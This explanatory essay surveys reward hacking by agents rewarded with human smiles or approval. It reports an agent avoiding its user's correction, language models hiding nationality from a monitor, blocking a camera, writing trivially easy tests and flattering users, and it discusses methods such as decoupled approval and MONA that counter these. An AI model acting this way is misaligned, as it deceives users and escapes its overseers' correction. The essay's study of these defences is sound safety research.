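A detector that is harder to fool may give more protection against people who try to exploit a machine. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes points out that anyone who cares about your wellbeing gives you a reason to display whatever feelings get results, or even to make yourself feel them. An owner could pretend to be miserable so that the robot does more work. If the robot responded to misery with comfort but no extra work, a lazy owner would have less reason to pretend. But even a perfect detector would respond to someone who had worked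 themselves into real misery.

### Checking the face against the voice

A designer can also require two signals to agree. In the one-channel example, the agent earned 0.90 by forcing smiles and 0.42 by helping people. Suppose the detector also detects warm voices. Each signal appears in 50 per cent of happy people and 10 per cent of others, and within each group the two are independent. The agent earns +1 for each person whose face and voice are both warm, −1 for each person with only a warm face, and 0 for everyone else. All these numbers are invented.

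If half the people are happy, both signals are warm in

0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.13

of them, and only the face is warm in

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17.

Doing nothing therefore earns 0.13 − 0.17 = −0.04 per person.

| What the agent does | Both warm | Only the face warm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Helps until 80 per cent are happy | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |
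| Forces 90 per cent to smile | 0.27 | 0.63 | −0.36 |
| Forces each signal 90 per cent of the time | 0.81 | 0.09 | +0.72 |
| Keeps every face blank | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking for a warm voice as well as a smile makes the detector harder to fool. Helping now works much better than forcing smiles, because a forced smile usually comes without a warm voice. But an agent that can force both signals does far better than one that helps.

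The last row of the table shows that under this rule an agent can earn more by preventing smiles altogether than by helping. This happens because even happy people often have a warm face without a warm voice, which triggers the penalty. A smaller penalty, between about 0.17 and 0.93, fixes this by making helping earn more than both forced smiles and blank faces. With a penalty of 0.5, helping earns 0.09, blank faces 0 and forced smiles −0.05.

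Forcing both signals still earns about 0.77 at that penalty, and no mismatch penalty, however large, would make helping the better choice. If the agent can already make 90 per cent of people smile, it only needs to raise the share with warm voices from the natural 30 per cent to just over 40 per cent to beat helping.

The two signals are also probably not independent, since a polite person who smiles is likely to sound pleasant too. If they were independent, someone in the example with a warm face and a warm voice would be happy with probability 0.25/0.26, or about 96 per cent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 83 per cent, the same as for a smile alone. It is therefore best to combine channels whose errors have different causes. For example, what a person says a week later, when the robot is out of the room, would add more information than a second camera.

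### Training on fakes

The designer can also train the detector to reject photographs, video screens, computer-generated faces and recordings of actors told to smile, in addition to drawings, masks and dolls. But the detector cannot learn to tell a real smile from a forced one if the two look and sound the same in the recordings it is trained on.

Better detectors can also lead to better fakes. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that American robins with experience of foreign eggs become more likely to reject them. In the paper's model, hosts become stricter as they learn more, and parasites' eggs come to match theirs more closely. Engineers can deliberately recreate this contest by having one program search for images that fool the detector and adding those images to the training set. But the agent may still fool the detector later by searching longer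 than that program did or trying things the program could not.

If the detector has learned to reject 95 of 100 kinds of fake, a cuckoo would do very badly against it. But a robot that tries one kind at random every minute would find one that works in 20 minutes on average, and could then use it until somebody notices.

The designer could punish failed attempts to make this search expensive. If a successful fake earns 3,600 points in the next hour, as the photograph did, an attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth 180 points before any punishment. A robot that can work this out will keep trying unless each failure costs more than 180/0.95, or about 189 points. Now suppose the detector mistakes 1 per cent of real smiles for fakes. The average real smile would earn about

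0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 189 = −0.90,

and the robot would learn to keep people from smiling. A severe punishment is safe only if the detector almost never accuses an honest smile.

### Refusing strange inputs and capping the reward

Another option is to measure how much each input differs from the training data and set the reward to zero above some threshold, however high the smile score. This should keep most molecular smiley faces and nightmarish patterns from earning a reward, since they score highly but look little like the examples the detector was trained on. Zero is better than a punishment because it gives the robot no reason to avoid people who look unusual.

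The filter doesn't catch fakes that look ordinary. A photograph of the owner and a smile forced by a threat can both closely resemble the training data. The agent may also find weak spots in the measure of strangeness, since that measure is itself a detector.

The main drawback is false negatives. If the threshold rejects 2 per cent of real smiles, many of those smiles will belong to the same few owners, such as someone with partial facial paralysis, and the robot could get almost no reward for making them happy. Birds can reduce this kind of error by changing their threshold. According to *Egg‐Inspection Frequency Predicts Egg Recognition but Not Ejection in a Cuckoo Host*, hosts are more likely to reject a foreign egg when the risk of parasitism is high. A detector could similarly be lenient in ordinary conversation and strict when the robot has just moved its own camera.

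Chatbot developers use a related precaution in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a *reward model* learns to predict which answers people will prefer. As Byrnes explains in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), training usually penalises the chatbot for straying too far from familiar behaviour, because the reward model is reliable only there. The penalty changes the training rule instead of the detector. Byrnes thinks such caution would not suit the powerful future AI he has in mind, because he expects it to need unfamiliar strategies to stop other, dangerous AIs, which a household robot does not need to do.

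A cap deals with extreme cues more directly. If s is the detector's score and m is the score of a broad but natural smile, the designer can pay

reward = min(s, m).

A grin wider than any human one then earns no more reward than a broad smile, so the agent gains nothing by seeking supernormal stimuli. The designer can no longer reward great joy more than ordinary cheerfulness, but that seems a minor drawback.

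Even with this cap, the robot can earn m every second from a fake that scores only m. The designer would also have to limit how much each person can contribute in a day. With a limit of ten points, the robot would get ten from the photograph instead of thousands, no more than it gets from smiles for tidying. But the photograph takes less work and is more reliable, so the robot might still choose it.

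Reed warblers may have something like a limit on how much they will feed one chick, and the cuckoo chick gets around it by sounding like a whole brood. A robot with a limit on the reward it gets from each person could get around it in the same way, by putting up photographs of four different people. To prevent this, the designer would need to fix the list of people in advance or have a reliable way of checking which people are real.

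### Whether the detector should keep learning

New fakes, new technologies and new ways of expressing happiness will appear after the designer has finished, so it seems the detector should keep learning. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes describes a problem with this, the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Visceral reactions are snap judgements that something is good or bad. A system learns them from *ground-truth labels*, the answers it treats as correct.

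Suppose the owner tells the household robot every evening whether they were really happy that day. If the detector keeps learning from these answers, it will eventually learn what produces a "yes", including pressure on the owner to give one, and the robot will come to want those things. Byrnes imagines an AI that gets good feedback by kidnapping people's families. He expects a learning algorithm to keep finding such errors.

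The reason to stop the detector from learning is that it then can't pick up these errors. People do something similar when they refuse to try cigarettes because they don't want to start craving them. A machine that already wanted the right things might protect those desires by avoiding experiences that would change them.

But stopping after a fixed time works only if the system learns the right lesson before the wrong one, and Byrnes thinks it may often learn the wrong one first. A machine would probably learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, because people who catch it are immediately and visibly annoyed. A robot might similarly learn to make its owner look happy before it learned to make them happy, and stopping the updates at that point would preserve the mistake.

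A detector that has stopped learning also has to apply old judgements to new situations. Byrnes gives the example of persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. This fits some of what we mean by helping a person and conflicts with the rest, and new technology could produce far stranger cases. A human who is unsure can think about the case and consult their feelings again, but the machine has only the associations it had when learning stopped.

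A commenter under Byrnes's essay replies that current AI models can already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they acquired in training. Byrnes answers a similar objection by saying that even science-fiction cases are not truly new to these models, because the models have learned from many stories about such cases. The models' ability is useful, but it may not extend to every situation a more powerful agent could create.

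A phobia shows that a reaction can persist without any learning to support it. If the thought of a spider is enough to cause fear, a harmless garden spider will also be frightening, and the brain may never get a signal that the fear was unnecessary. Byrnes once associated paused learning with kindness, but he now thinks that paused learning alone produces phobias and excessive caution. An agent is kind only if its reward responds to the right thing.

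He finds both sides of the dilemma unacceptable but leans towards continued learning, partly because people's values already change as they meet new situations, and people don't usually wish their values had been frozen in childhood. He also hopes that an AI with good values would look ahead and protect the ones that matter to it. That hope depends on the values already being good, so it doesn't help a designer whose detector is still shaping the agent's values.

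A detector can also learn only in some circumstances. In Byrnes's theory, for example, the brain's detector of other people learns mainly when somebody is actually there. A designer could let the smile detector learn only from people the robot never meets, so that the robot has no easy way to influence the labels. But the detector would then learn little about situations that only the robot creates.

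## Removing the agent's gain from producing the signal

Checking several channels and capping the reward make it harder for a household robot to fake its owner's happiness, but some fakes will probably still get past the detector. A designer who accepts these mistakes can also change what the robot gains by causing them.

### Why a better learner does not escape

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in a general form. An agent moves between situations, which they call *states*. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, which measures how well the agent is doing what the designer wants. The agent sees only an observed reward,

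r̂(s) = C(s, r(s)),

where C is the *corruption function*. In most states C changes nothing and the two rewards are equal. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. A photograph of a smile in front of the camera has the same effect.

However clever the robot is, it cannot work out from the rewards it observes that the reward in the shower is false. There could be a second world in which every true reward is reversed, so that r(s) becomes 1 − r(s), and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards stay the same. People in the first world love a home-cooked dinner and hate threats, while people in the second have the opposite preferences, but the robot observes the same rewards in both worlds and so behaves the same way. Over t steps its true rewards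 in the two worlds add up to t, so whatever it gains in one world it loses in the other. More data or computing power would not help, because the data are identical in both worlds.

Designers know something about how their sensors fail, so Everitt and colleagues added assumptions that make the agent's task easier. The agent can go to any state and stay there, high true rewards are common, and only two of the n states that might be corrupt really are. In the worst case, an agent that maximises observed reward still falls short of the best possible true reward by 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.99 when n is 100.

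An agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After visiting every state, it settles in one whose observed reward it considers the best sign of a high true reward. If that state is corrupt, nothing the agent observes there will reveal the mistake. A robot would do better in a typical house than in the worst case, but one that searches for high rewards is more likely to end up in states with inflated rewards than one that picks states at random.

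### Evidence from somewhere else

The robot in the shower could learn the shower's true reward if it could also get information about the shower while in the kitchen. Suppose the true reward in each room is either 0 or 1, and at most one room corrupts what the robot observes there. An ordinary learner, which observes only the room it is in, sees 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Both observations could be correct, but the shower's true reward could also be 0, or the kitchen's could be 1. Now suppose the robot receives a report in each room that covers both rooms, and both reports give 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. Those values must be right, because at least one of the reports is uncorrupted.

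More generally, if at most q states corrupt the reports, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking a majority vote, so five are enough if two might be corrupt. A single report is enough if it comes from a state the designer knows is safe, such as the laboratory. Everitt and colleagues suggest that careful human evaluations and stories about how people live could provide such reports. Watching a person's current actions is less useful because it mostly gives information about nearby states.

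The vote works only if the errors depend on where the robot is. If its owner has come to believe that forced cheerfulness is good for the family, the reports will contain the same error in every room.

An agent without any outside evidence can still protect itself somewhat by choosing at random among the states that look good enough, a method called *quantilisation*. Everitt and colleagues tested it on a small grid with up to four good squares worth 0.9 each and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth 0. With four good squares, a standard learning program observed an average reward of 0.92 per step, but its true reward was less than 0.01. An agent that chose among squares with an observed reward of at least 0.8 got a true reward of 0.77, but only 0.05 when there was one good square. Quantilisation therefore needs good options to outnumber corrupt ones, which may not be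 the case for a household robot, since it may well find more ways to fake a smile than to make somebody happy.

### Judging plans by today's reward function

A machine that can edit its own program could rewrite the rule that counts smiles rather than produce any. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes a remedy that several researchers, including Hibbard, had worked on.

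1. For each available plan, predict the states of the world that would follow.
2. Score those states with the reward function the machine has now, even if the plan would change that function.
3. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

If θ is the settings of the reward function, the machine at time k adds up R(sₜ; θₖ) over future times t, using its current settings, instead of R(sₜ; θₜ), which uses the settings it will have at each time t. The table applies both rules to the invented choice between cooking dinner and threatening the diners, with a third plan added.

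| Plan | Score from the function in force later | Score from today's function |
|---|---|---|
| Cook dinner for four people | 4 | 4 |
| Threaten them until they smile | 40 | 40 |
| Rewrite the function to report a million smiles | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The plan to rewrite the function now scores 0, because it leads to a future with no smiles as measured by today's function. But the plan to use threats still scores 40, because the diners really would be smiling and their faces are part of the world that the function evaluates.

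Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the reward function from tampering with its input. Putting a photograph in front of the camera tampers with the input, and a machine that judges its plans by today's reward function would still gain from doing so if that function scores camera images. Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the machine's beliefs removes this gain. Neither method removes the gain from threatening people to make them smile, because those smiles are real. Everitt and colleagues say their methods leave open the problem of choosing what to reward.

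This remedy can also make a machine resist correction. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid is supposed to push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function rewards it for collecting rocks. If it walks past the user, the user corrects the function. An agent that foresees the correction and judges the result by its current function has a reason to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its current function would control all its later actions has no such reason. It walks past the user, gets the correction and gathers diamonds. A designer who expects to revise the definition of happiness should want the second kind of agent.

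These conclusions come from reasoning about ideal agents, not from training real ones, and they depend on assumptions that could fail in a home. One assumption is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read a robot's reward function and trusted the robot more when they liked it, the robot might gain by changing its reward function.

### Asking about a different action

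*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a person's approval, meaning their judgement of how good an action is given its later consequences. Approval alone does not solve the problem, because a robot that forces its owner to smile is then seeking approval from the person it has just forced. *Decoupled approval* separates the action the agent asks about from the one it carries out.

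1. The agent chooses an action to carry out, with probabilities set by its current habits.
2. It independently chooses an action to ask about, using the same probabilities. The two may happen to be the same.
3. It carries out the action from step 1.
4. The person gives feedback on the action from step 2, which may reach the agent in corrupted form.
5. The agent uses this feedback to make the action it asked about more or less likely in future.

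Suppose the robot is equally likely to help its owner or force a smile. Helping has a true approval of 1, and forcing a smile has a true approval of 0. Forcing a smile also corrupts any feedback given at that moment, setting it to 2. These numbers are also invented.

| Action carried out | Feedback when the robot asks about helping | Feedback when the robot asks about forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | 1 | 0 |
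| Forcing | 2 | 2 |
| *Average* | *1.5* | *1* |

With ordinary feedback, the robot always asks about what it has just done. Helping scores 1 and forcing a smile scores 2, so the robot learns to force smiles. With decoupled feedback, helping scores 1.5 and forcing a smile scores 1, so the robot learns to help. The feedback is as corrupted as before, but the corruption now raises the scores of both actions equally often.

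If the robot forces smiles with probability p, helping averages 1 + p and forcing averages 2p, so helping leads by 1 − p. The lead is positive unless the robot always forces smiles, but it can be very small. At p = 0.9 it is only 0.1, so a robot that already forced smiles most of the time would unlearn the habit slowly.

Uesato and colleagues' theorem covers a slightly different case, in which the corruption adds a fixed amount to every answer instead of replacing the answer. Helping then scores exactly 1 higher at any p, and on average the training changes the agent just as honest feedback would.

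Both results require that the corruption not depend on which action the robot asks about. A drug that made the owner approve of everything would meet this condition, but a threat that made the owner praise threats in particular would violate it. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises the feedback given about that same action, and they accept that their assumption is too strong for many real situations.

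Suppose it fails, so that forcing a smile leaves feedback about helping at 1 but raises feedback about forcing to 10. Helping then averages 1 and forcing averages 10p, where p is the fraction of the time the robot forces smiles. If p is 5 per cent, forcing averages 0.5, which is less than helping, so the robot gradually stops doing it. If p is 20 per cent, forcing averages 2 and the robot learns to do it more. Decoupling would still protect a robot that rarely tried such an action, but it could make matters worse for one that began training with a strong tendency towards it.

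### Blocks that store the feedback

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

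| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, stored out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent is probably about the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Decoupling worked less well with Q-learning, another learning method, where it reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent.

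Ordinary approval, without decoupling, produced most of the improvement. The agent learned from the feedback on one action at a time, so it had no reason to travel to the blocks. It gathered apples until it happened to come across a block, threw the block to get high feedback, and went back to gathering apples. This would help less with a household robot, because its owner's face is nearly always on its route.

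A robot trained against a detector of forced smiles might learn to evade it, as happened with the tampering detector. That detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that had trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

### Approving one step at a time

A robot can produce smiles through several steps that each look innocent. Suppose it puts its owner's keys in a drawer, which a person watching might see as tidying, then finds them an hour later and earns ten grateful smiles. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the later reward, so the robot learns to hide keys.

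In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that removes this credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", where *myopic* means short-sighted. The method has three parts.

1. The agent takes a single step, such as putting the keys away.
2. An overseer judges how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without observing what it leads to.
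3. Training adjusts the step according to its immediate reward plus this approval, and ignores everything that comes later.

Putting the keys in a drawer looks no more useful to the overseer than leaving them on the table, and it takes a little effort, so the robot has no reason to learn it. This works even if the overseer suspects nothing. The robot can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer beforehand.

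Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which bad programs could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by tests neither model had seen.

In another setting, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. It called a Welsh applicant's ratio of debt to income very low, but warned that an English applicant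 with the same figures had very little disposable income. A second model checked the summaries for mentions of nationality and found almost none. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third setting is closest to a robot with a camera. An agent on a grid is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects the box going in. The agent can score twice by blocking the camera with one of the boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports, from data the original team released, that ordinary training led to blocking the camera in 91.5 per cent of cases and to the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0 and 99.9 per cent.

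The protection disappears if the approval depends on what happened. When Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the loan model make the decision and used the result to score the summary, the hidden nationality reappeared in the summary. So a designer can't score the robot's earlier steps by the owner's later smiles, although plentiful smiles were a main attraction of a social reward. The overseer can still learn what people tend to like from reactions in other households, and then judge this robot's steps without seeing how they turn out.

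MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as threatening the diners or giving an insincere compliment. The robot still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single steps are usually easier to check, and advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

### Flattery and brainwashing

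How an agent tries to win approval also depends on whether it wants that approval in the short term or the long run. Byrnes imagines asking a very capable machine for a plan to keep AI safe. If it only wants people to be pleased with its answer in the short term, it will at best write something convincing, whether or not the plan would work. He thinks people are easy to convince of bad plans in this field, since the experts keep disagreeing about which plans are good. If the machine wants people to be pleased in the long run, he expects worse, because it would have a reason to take control and brainwash them into being pleased.

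A household robot could fail in the same two ways on a smaller scale. It would praise its owner's terrible singing if it were rewarded for immediate approval. If the reward depended on approval over the next ten years, the robot might discourage the owner from seeing friends who criticise it. Shortening the horizon, as MONA does, removes the incentive to interfere with those friendships but not the incentive to flatter.

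People want approval too, yet most don't spend their lives in groups that exist only for mutual admiration. When a reader asked Byrnes why not, he suggested that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone who feels important to us. We start to take a friend for granted if they will admire us whatever we do. A designer could imitate this by giving the robot less reward for approval it was certain to get. This would make a thoroughly brainwashed owner less rewarding, but the robot might then prefer to keep its owner uncertain, or look for strangers to impress.

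Byrnes has also explored an *act-based* alternative, based on the approval-directed agents that AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed in 2014. Such an agent chooses an action because the person would approve of it, not because it will cause the person to feel approval. In the singing example, the owner might be delighted by the compliment but would disapprove of "telling me a comforting lie so that I will like you". An act-based robot would respond to this disapproval even if the owner never found out about the lie.

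Byrnes doubts that a machine can be safe if it ruthlessly pursues any single result, and he hopes to make it also value honesty and sincere helpfulness for their own sake.

The hard part is training the judgement of the act. If the robot learns what its owner approves of by giving compliments and watching the reactions, it will learn that comforting lies are good. It would be better for the designer to describe the act, and the reason for it, to people who are not receiving the compliment, and have them judge it. This also resembles decoupling, because the lie cannot influence the people who judge it.

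### What approval costs

Giving approval takes people far more work than smiling. The agents in the apple experiment trained for roughly 100 million steps. A person judging one step every second would need more than three years without a break, so Uesato and colleagues used a program as the judge. They also mention methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, so the human work could be reduced a great deal. But questions about actions the robot did not take are harder to answer, because the person has to imagine the results.

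A designer could train a program to predict people's approval, but that program would be another detector with its own weak spots. Heath tried this on the camera task, using one program to predict the intended behaviour and another to predict cheating. The agent trained on the best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had learned very little. This is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that fails at its task will usually fail at cheating too.

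Step-by-step approval also makes an agent less useful when the best plan is one that nobody would think of. In 2016 AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it, because no overseer would have approved it. A household robot might miss an odd change of routine that would make its owner much happier. That seems a small loss in a home, where a surprising plan is as likely to be alarming as brilliant. In early 2025 the team did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, which it thought could do only limited harm.

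The hardest case is an owner whose approval the robot has already shaped. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gradually makes its user easier to satisfy. Decoupled approval is meant to remove the incentive to do this, but it assumes that the approval is accurate. If years of flattery have taught the owner to value flattery, the owner's approval will still be biased toward it, even when the robot asks about a separate action or about one step at a time.

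Everitt and colleagues discuss a method that could help in their work on reward tampering. The agent estimates what reward function the person would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless course of action, such as standing in the hall and answering questions. It then pursues that function, so it gains nothing by changing the person's mind. The estimate requires a good model of how people form their opinions, and it can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real change of mind. If it introduced its owner to chess and the owner came to love the game, it would keep acting as if the owner had never learned to play.

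## Training and testing agents rewarded by expressions

Researchers have trained several machines using human expressions as rewards, and most learned what their designers hoped. How reassuring this is depends on whether the machines had other ways to get the reward. A robot that can get a smile only by doing its job well will do its job well, but this doesn't show how it would behave if it could also hold a photograph of a smile up to its camera.

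### Infants who keep their mothers smiling

Babies begin to smile at faces and voices at six to eight weeks, according to *Smiling in time*, and they soon play smiling games with their parents. In *Infants Time Their Smiles to Make Their Moms Smile*, Ruvolo, Messinger and Movellan (2015) used the timing of these games to infer what each partner was trying to achieve. They studied 13 mothers and their babies in weekly sessions when the babies were between 4 and 17 weeks old, and analysed only the periods when the baby was looking at the mother.

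Their method, *inverse optimal control*, works backwards from behaviour to a goal. For the babies, it had four steps.

1. Build a model that predicts when the mother will start and stop smiling.
2. Assume that the baby has a particular goal, such as having both of them smile.
3. Calculate when the baby should smile to achieve that goal as fully as possible.
4. Compare this ideal timing with the baby's actual timing, then repeat with other goals.

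The researchers compared four goals: both smiling, neither smiling, only the mother smiling and only the baby smiling. For 11 of the 13 babies, the best fit was only the mother smiling. Ten of the 13 mothers timed their smiles as if they wanted both to smile.

A baby with this goal still has to smile sometimes, because a mother who smiles alone for long will probably stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mother stops after 5 seconds if the baby never smiles, and starts again 20 seconds later. She then smiles alone for 5 seconds in every 25, or 20 per cent of the time. If the baby smiles for one second in every five, and this keeps her smiling for 30 seconds before the same 20-second break, she smiles alone for 24 seconds in every 50, or 48 per cent of the time.

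The babies may not know they are doing this. Ruvolo and colleagues use "goal" to mean whatever result the timing tends to produce. They tested only four possible goals, so the babies' goal could instead be something that usually accompanies a mother's solo smile, such as a particular kind of smile.

To check the result, the researchers programmed Diego-San, a childlike robot, with the infants' strategy and had 32 students each play with it for four three-minute periods. The infant strategy produced more time with only the student smiling than any of three alternatives. Two of the alternatives were easy to beat because they made the robot copy the student's expression all or some of the time, which leaves fewer moments when the student smiles alone. The third, a replay of the robot's smiles from the previous student's session, was the fairest comparison.

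The babies and the robot could only smile at a real person or stop, so neither could fake a smile. Even so, the signal differed slightly from what people liked. The students rated the robot more highly the longer they and the robot smiled together (a correlation of 0.57), but time spent smiling alone had no significant relation to their ratings. Rewarding a robot for adults' solo smiles would therefore be a poor way to train it to be liked.

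### Machines that learned from real faces

The main experiments with real faces date from 2016 to 2020 and used small, specialised programs, so they belong to the history of the subject. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a robot that predates these experiments and learned significantly faster when it could use a person's expressions, though the person had to wear nine stickers so that the software could recognise the expressions.

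In *Face valuing*, Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) had a simulated gripper choose a grip for each of a series of objects. A webcam tracked 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth. When the gripper did something wrong, the user pressed a button that deducted 5 points and sent it back to the start. In the hardest version, every object was new. Over 15 objects, the user pressed the button about 137 times on average for an agent that received the face data, and about 624 times for one that received only the current grip and object. The first agent had learned to switch grips until the user gave it an approving look.

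All of these results came from one well-trained user, whom the researchers had asked to make clear, repeatable expressions. The comparison also favored the agent that used the face, because the other agent's label for each new object didn't indicate which grip would fit. The gripper could not fake approval, since it could change only its grip and position. The design is still sensible, because the face gave the agent information while the reward came from the button. An approving look that kept leading to button presses would therefore have lost its value.

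Pressing a button takes effort, however, so Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, wanted to use reactions that people give without trying to teach. Seventeen people watched a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. Their pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care, but nobody told them that their faces would train anything. A neural network then learned to guess from their faces and head movements which of the three events had occurred.

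Ten new people then watched the taxi live. It used their reactions to update its estimates of what each kind of object was worth, and drove according to the most likely ranking. With nine of the ten it did better than random driving, and with seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. This is a modest success, but the task is hard. Only one of the six researchers did significantly better than chance when trying to rank the objects by watching the first group's faces.

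The taxi could affect people's faces only by driving. It had no incentive to drive in a way that would change their expressions, because it treated them as evidence about the reward and not as the reward itself. Cui and colleagues worry more about people manipulating robots than about robots manipulating people. Someone who knows that a hospital robot adapts to people's reactions could fake displeasure to influence what it does, at other people's expense.

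In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues used viewers' facial expressions to tune a drawing program. They recorded 28 people's reactions to 334 of its sketches of cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. One network learned to predict a viewer's expression from the list of 128 numbers that the program turns into a sketch, and another learned to adjust those numbers to raise predicted amusement and contentment and lower predicted sadness and concentration. In a test with 76 people, the tuned program's sketches drew significantly more amusement and less sadness than the original's. In a second test, people preferred the tuned program's sketches about 62 per cent of the time (2,843 choices to 1,770).

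The second test is valuable because it measured people's opinions instead of counting their smiles again. The program could not interfere with the webcam or the viewer, so it could get smiles only by drawing, but some drawings may get smiles more easily than others. The tuned cats had larger, smiling faces, and people may partly have been smiling back. Viewers also smiled at the idea of a machine that draws and at their own faces on the screen, and one beamed at a scribble. An agent that controlled the screen could have earned a high reward by showing viewers their own faces.

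Jaques and colleagues argue that an agent motivated by people's expressed satisfaction will be less likely to act against human interests. This is plausible for the program in their experiment, which can only draw cats, but they did not test the claim on agents that can do more.

The last of these experiments used smiles to encourage a machine to explore. Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019), in *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, filmed five people driving through a simulated maze for about 11 minutes each, and trained a network to predict from the view ahead how much the driver would smile. They then added this prediction to an existing driving program's score for each steering angle, and the program chose the angle with the best total.

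| Driving program | Average time before a collision | Average area covered |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a human driver | 53 seconds | 727 square metres |
| The same, with predicted smiles | 80 seconds | 1,059 square metres |
| The same, with predicted signs of stress | 88 seconds | 953 square metres |

The car guided by smiles covered more ground before crashing than either of the others. But it covered slightly less ground per second than the plain imitator, so it explored more mainly because it drove for longer. No human face was present while it drove, and it did not learn from the smiles it predicted. It might have been attracted to a wall that resembled whatever had amused the drivers, but it could not build such a wall itself.

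Some later work has looked for signals closer to the person's own judgement. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simulated robot arm that learned from decoded brain signals to move objects around obstacles. It did about as well as an arm trained with a detailed hand-written reward. A simulated arm cannot interfere with a real brain, so this experiment also doesn't test whether an agent would fake the signals.

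### Language models and simulated feelings

Researchers later revived the idea on a larger scale, using language models to simulate people instead of relying on real ones. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a user with a personality, a problem, a goal and a hidden intention. After each reply from a second, smaller model, the first model estimated how the reply would make the user feel and updated an emotion score between 0 and 100. The smaller model's reward was the final score divided by 100.

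Training used 500 such scenarios. The best version of the smaller model scored 79.2 on a test of emotional support, up from 13.3 before training and close to the leading commercial models of the time. It lost very little mathematical ability. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76 to 9 per cent.

A chatbot, unlike a gripper or a taxi, has an obvious way to fake its signal, which is to flatter the user. RLVER's main test could not detect flattery because the emotion score is the only record of how the simulated user is doing, so anything that raises the score counts as making the user happier. By default, the same language model also played the user in both training and testing. As training went on, the chatbot praised people much more and rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a move from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, but flattery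 would produce the same pattern. They also show that the chatbot did not score higher simply by writing longer replies.

In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the share of RLVER's simulated users who privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, which is normally about a quarter. They trained copies of the same small model with this share set at 0, 12, 25 or 50 per cent and changed nothing else. They then gave each copy 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had already judged half the posters to be at fault, so the researchers could compare the models' answers with a standard that did not depend on a user's feelings.

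The original model told 34 per cent of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, and each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 or 4 points. Among the models trained with a quarter or half validation-seekers, the rate rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, only slightly less than the 13 points for those who did not ask.

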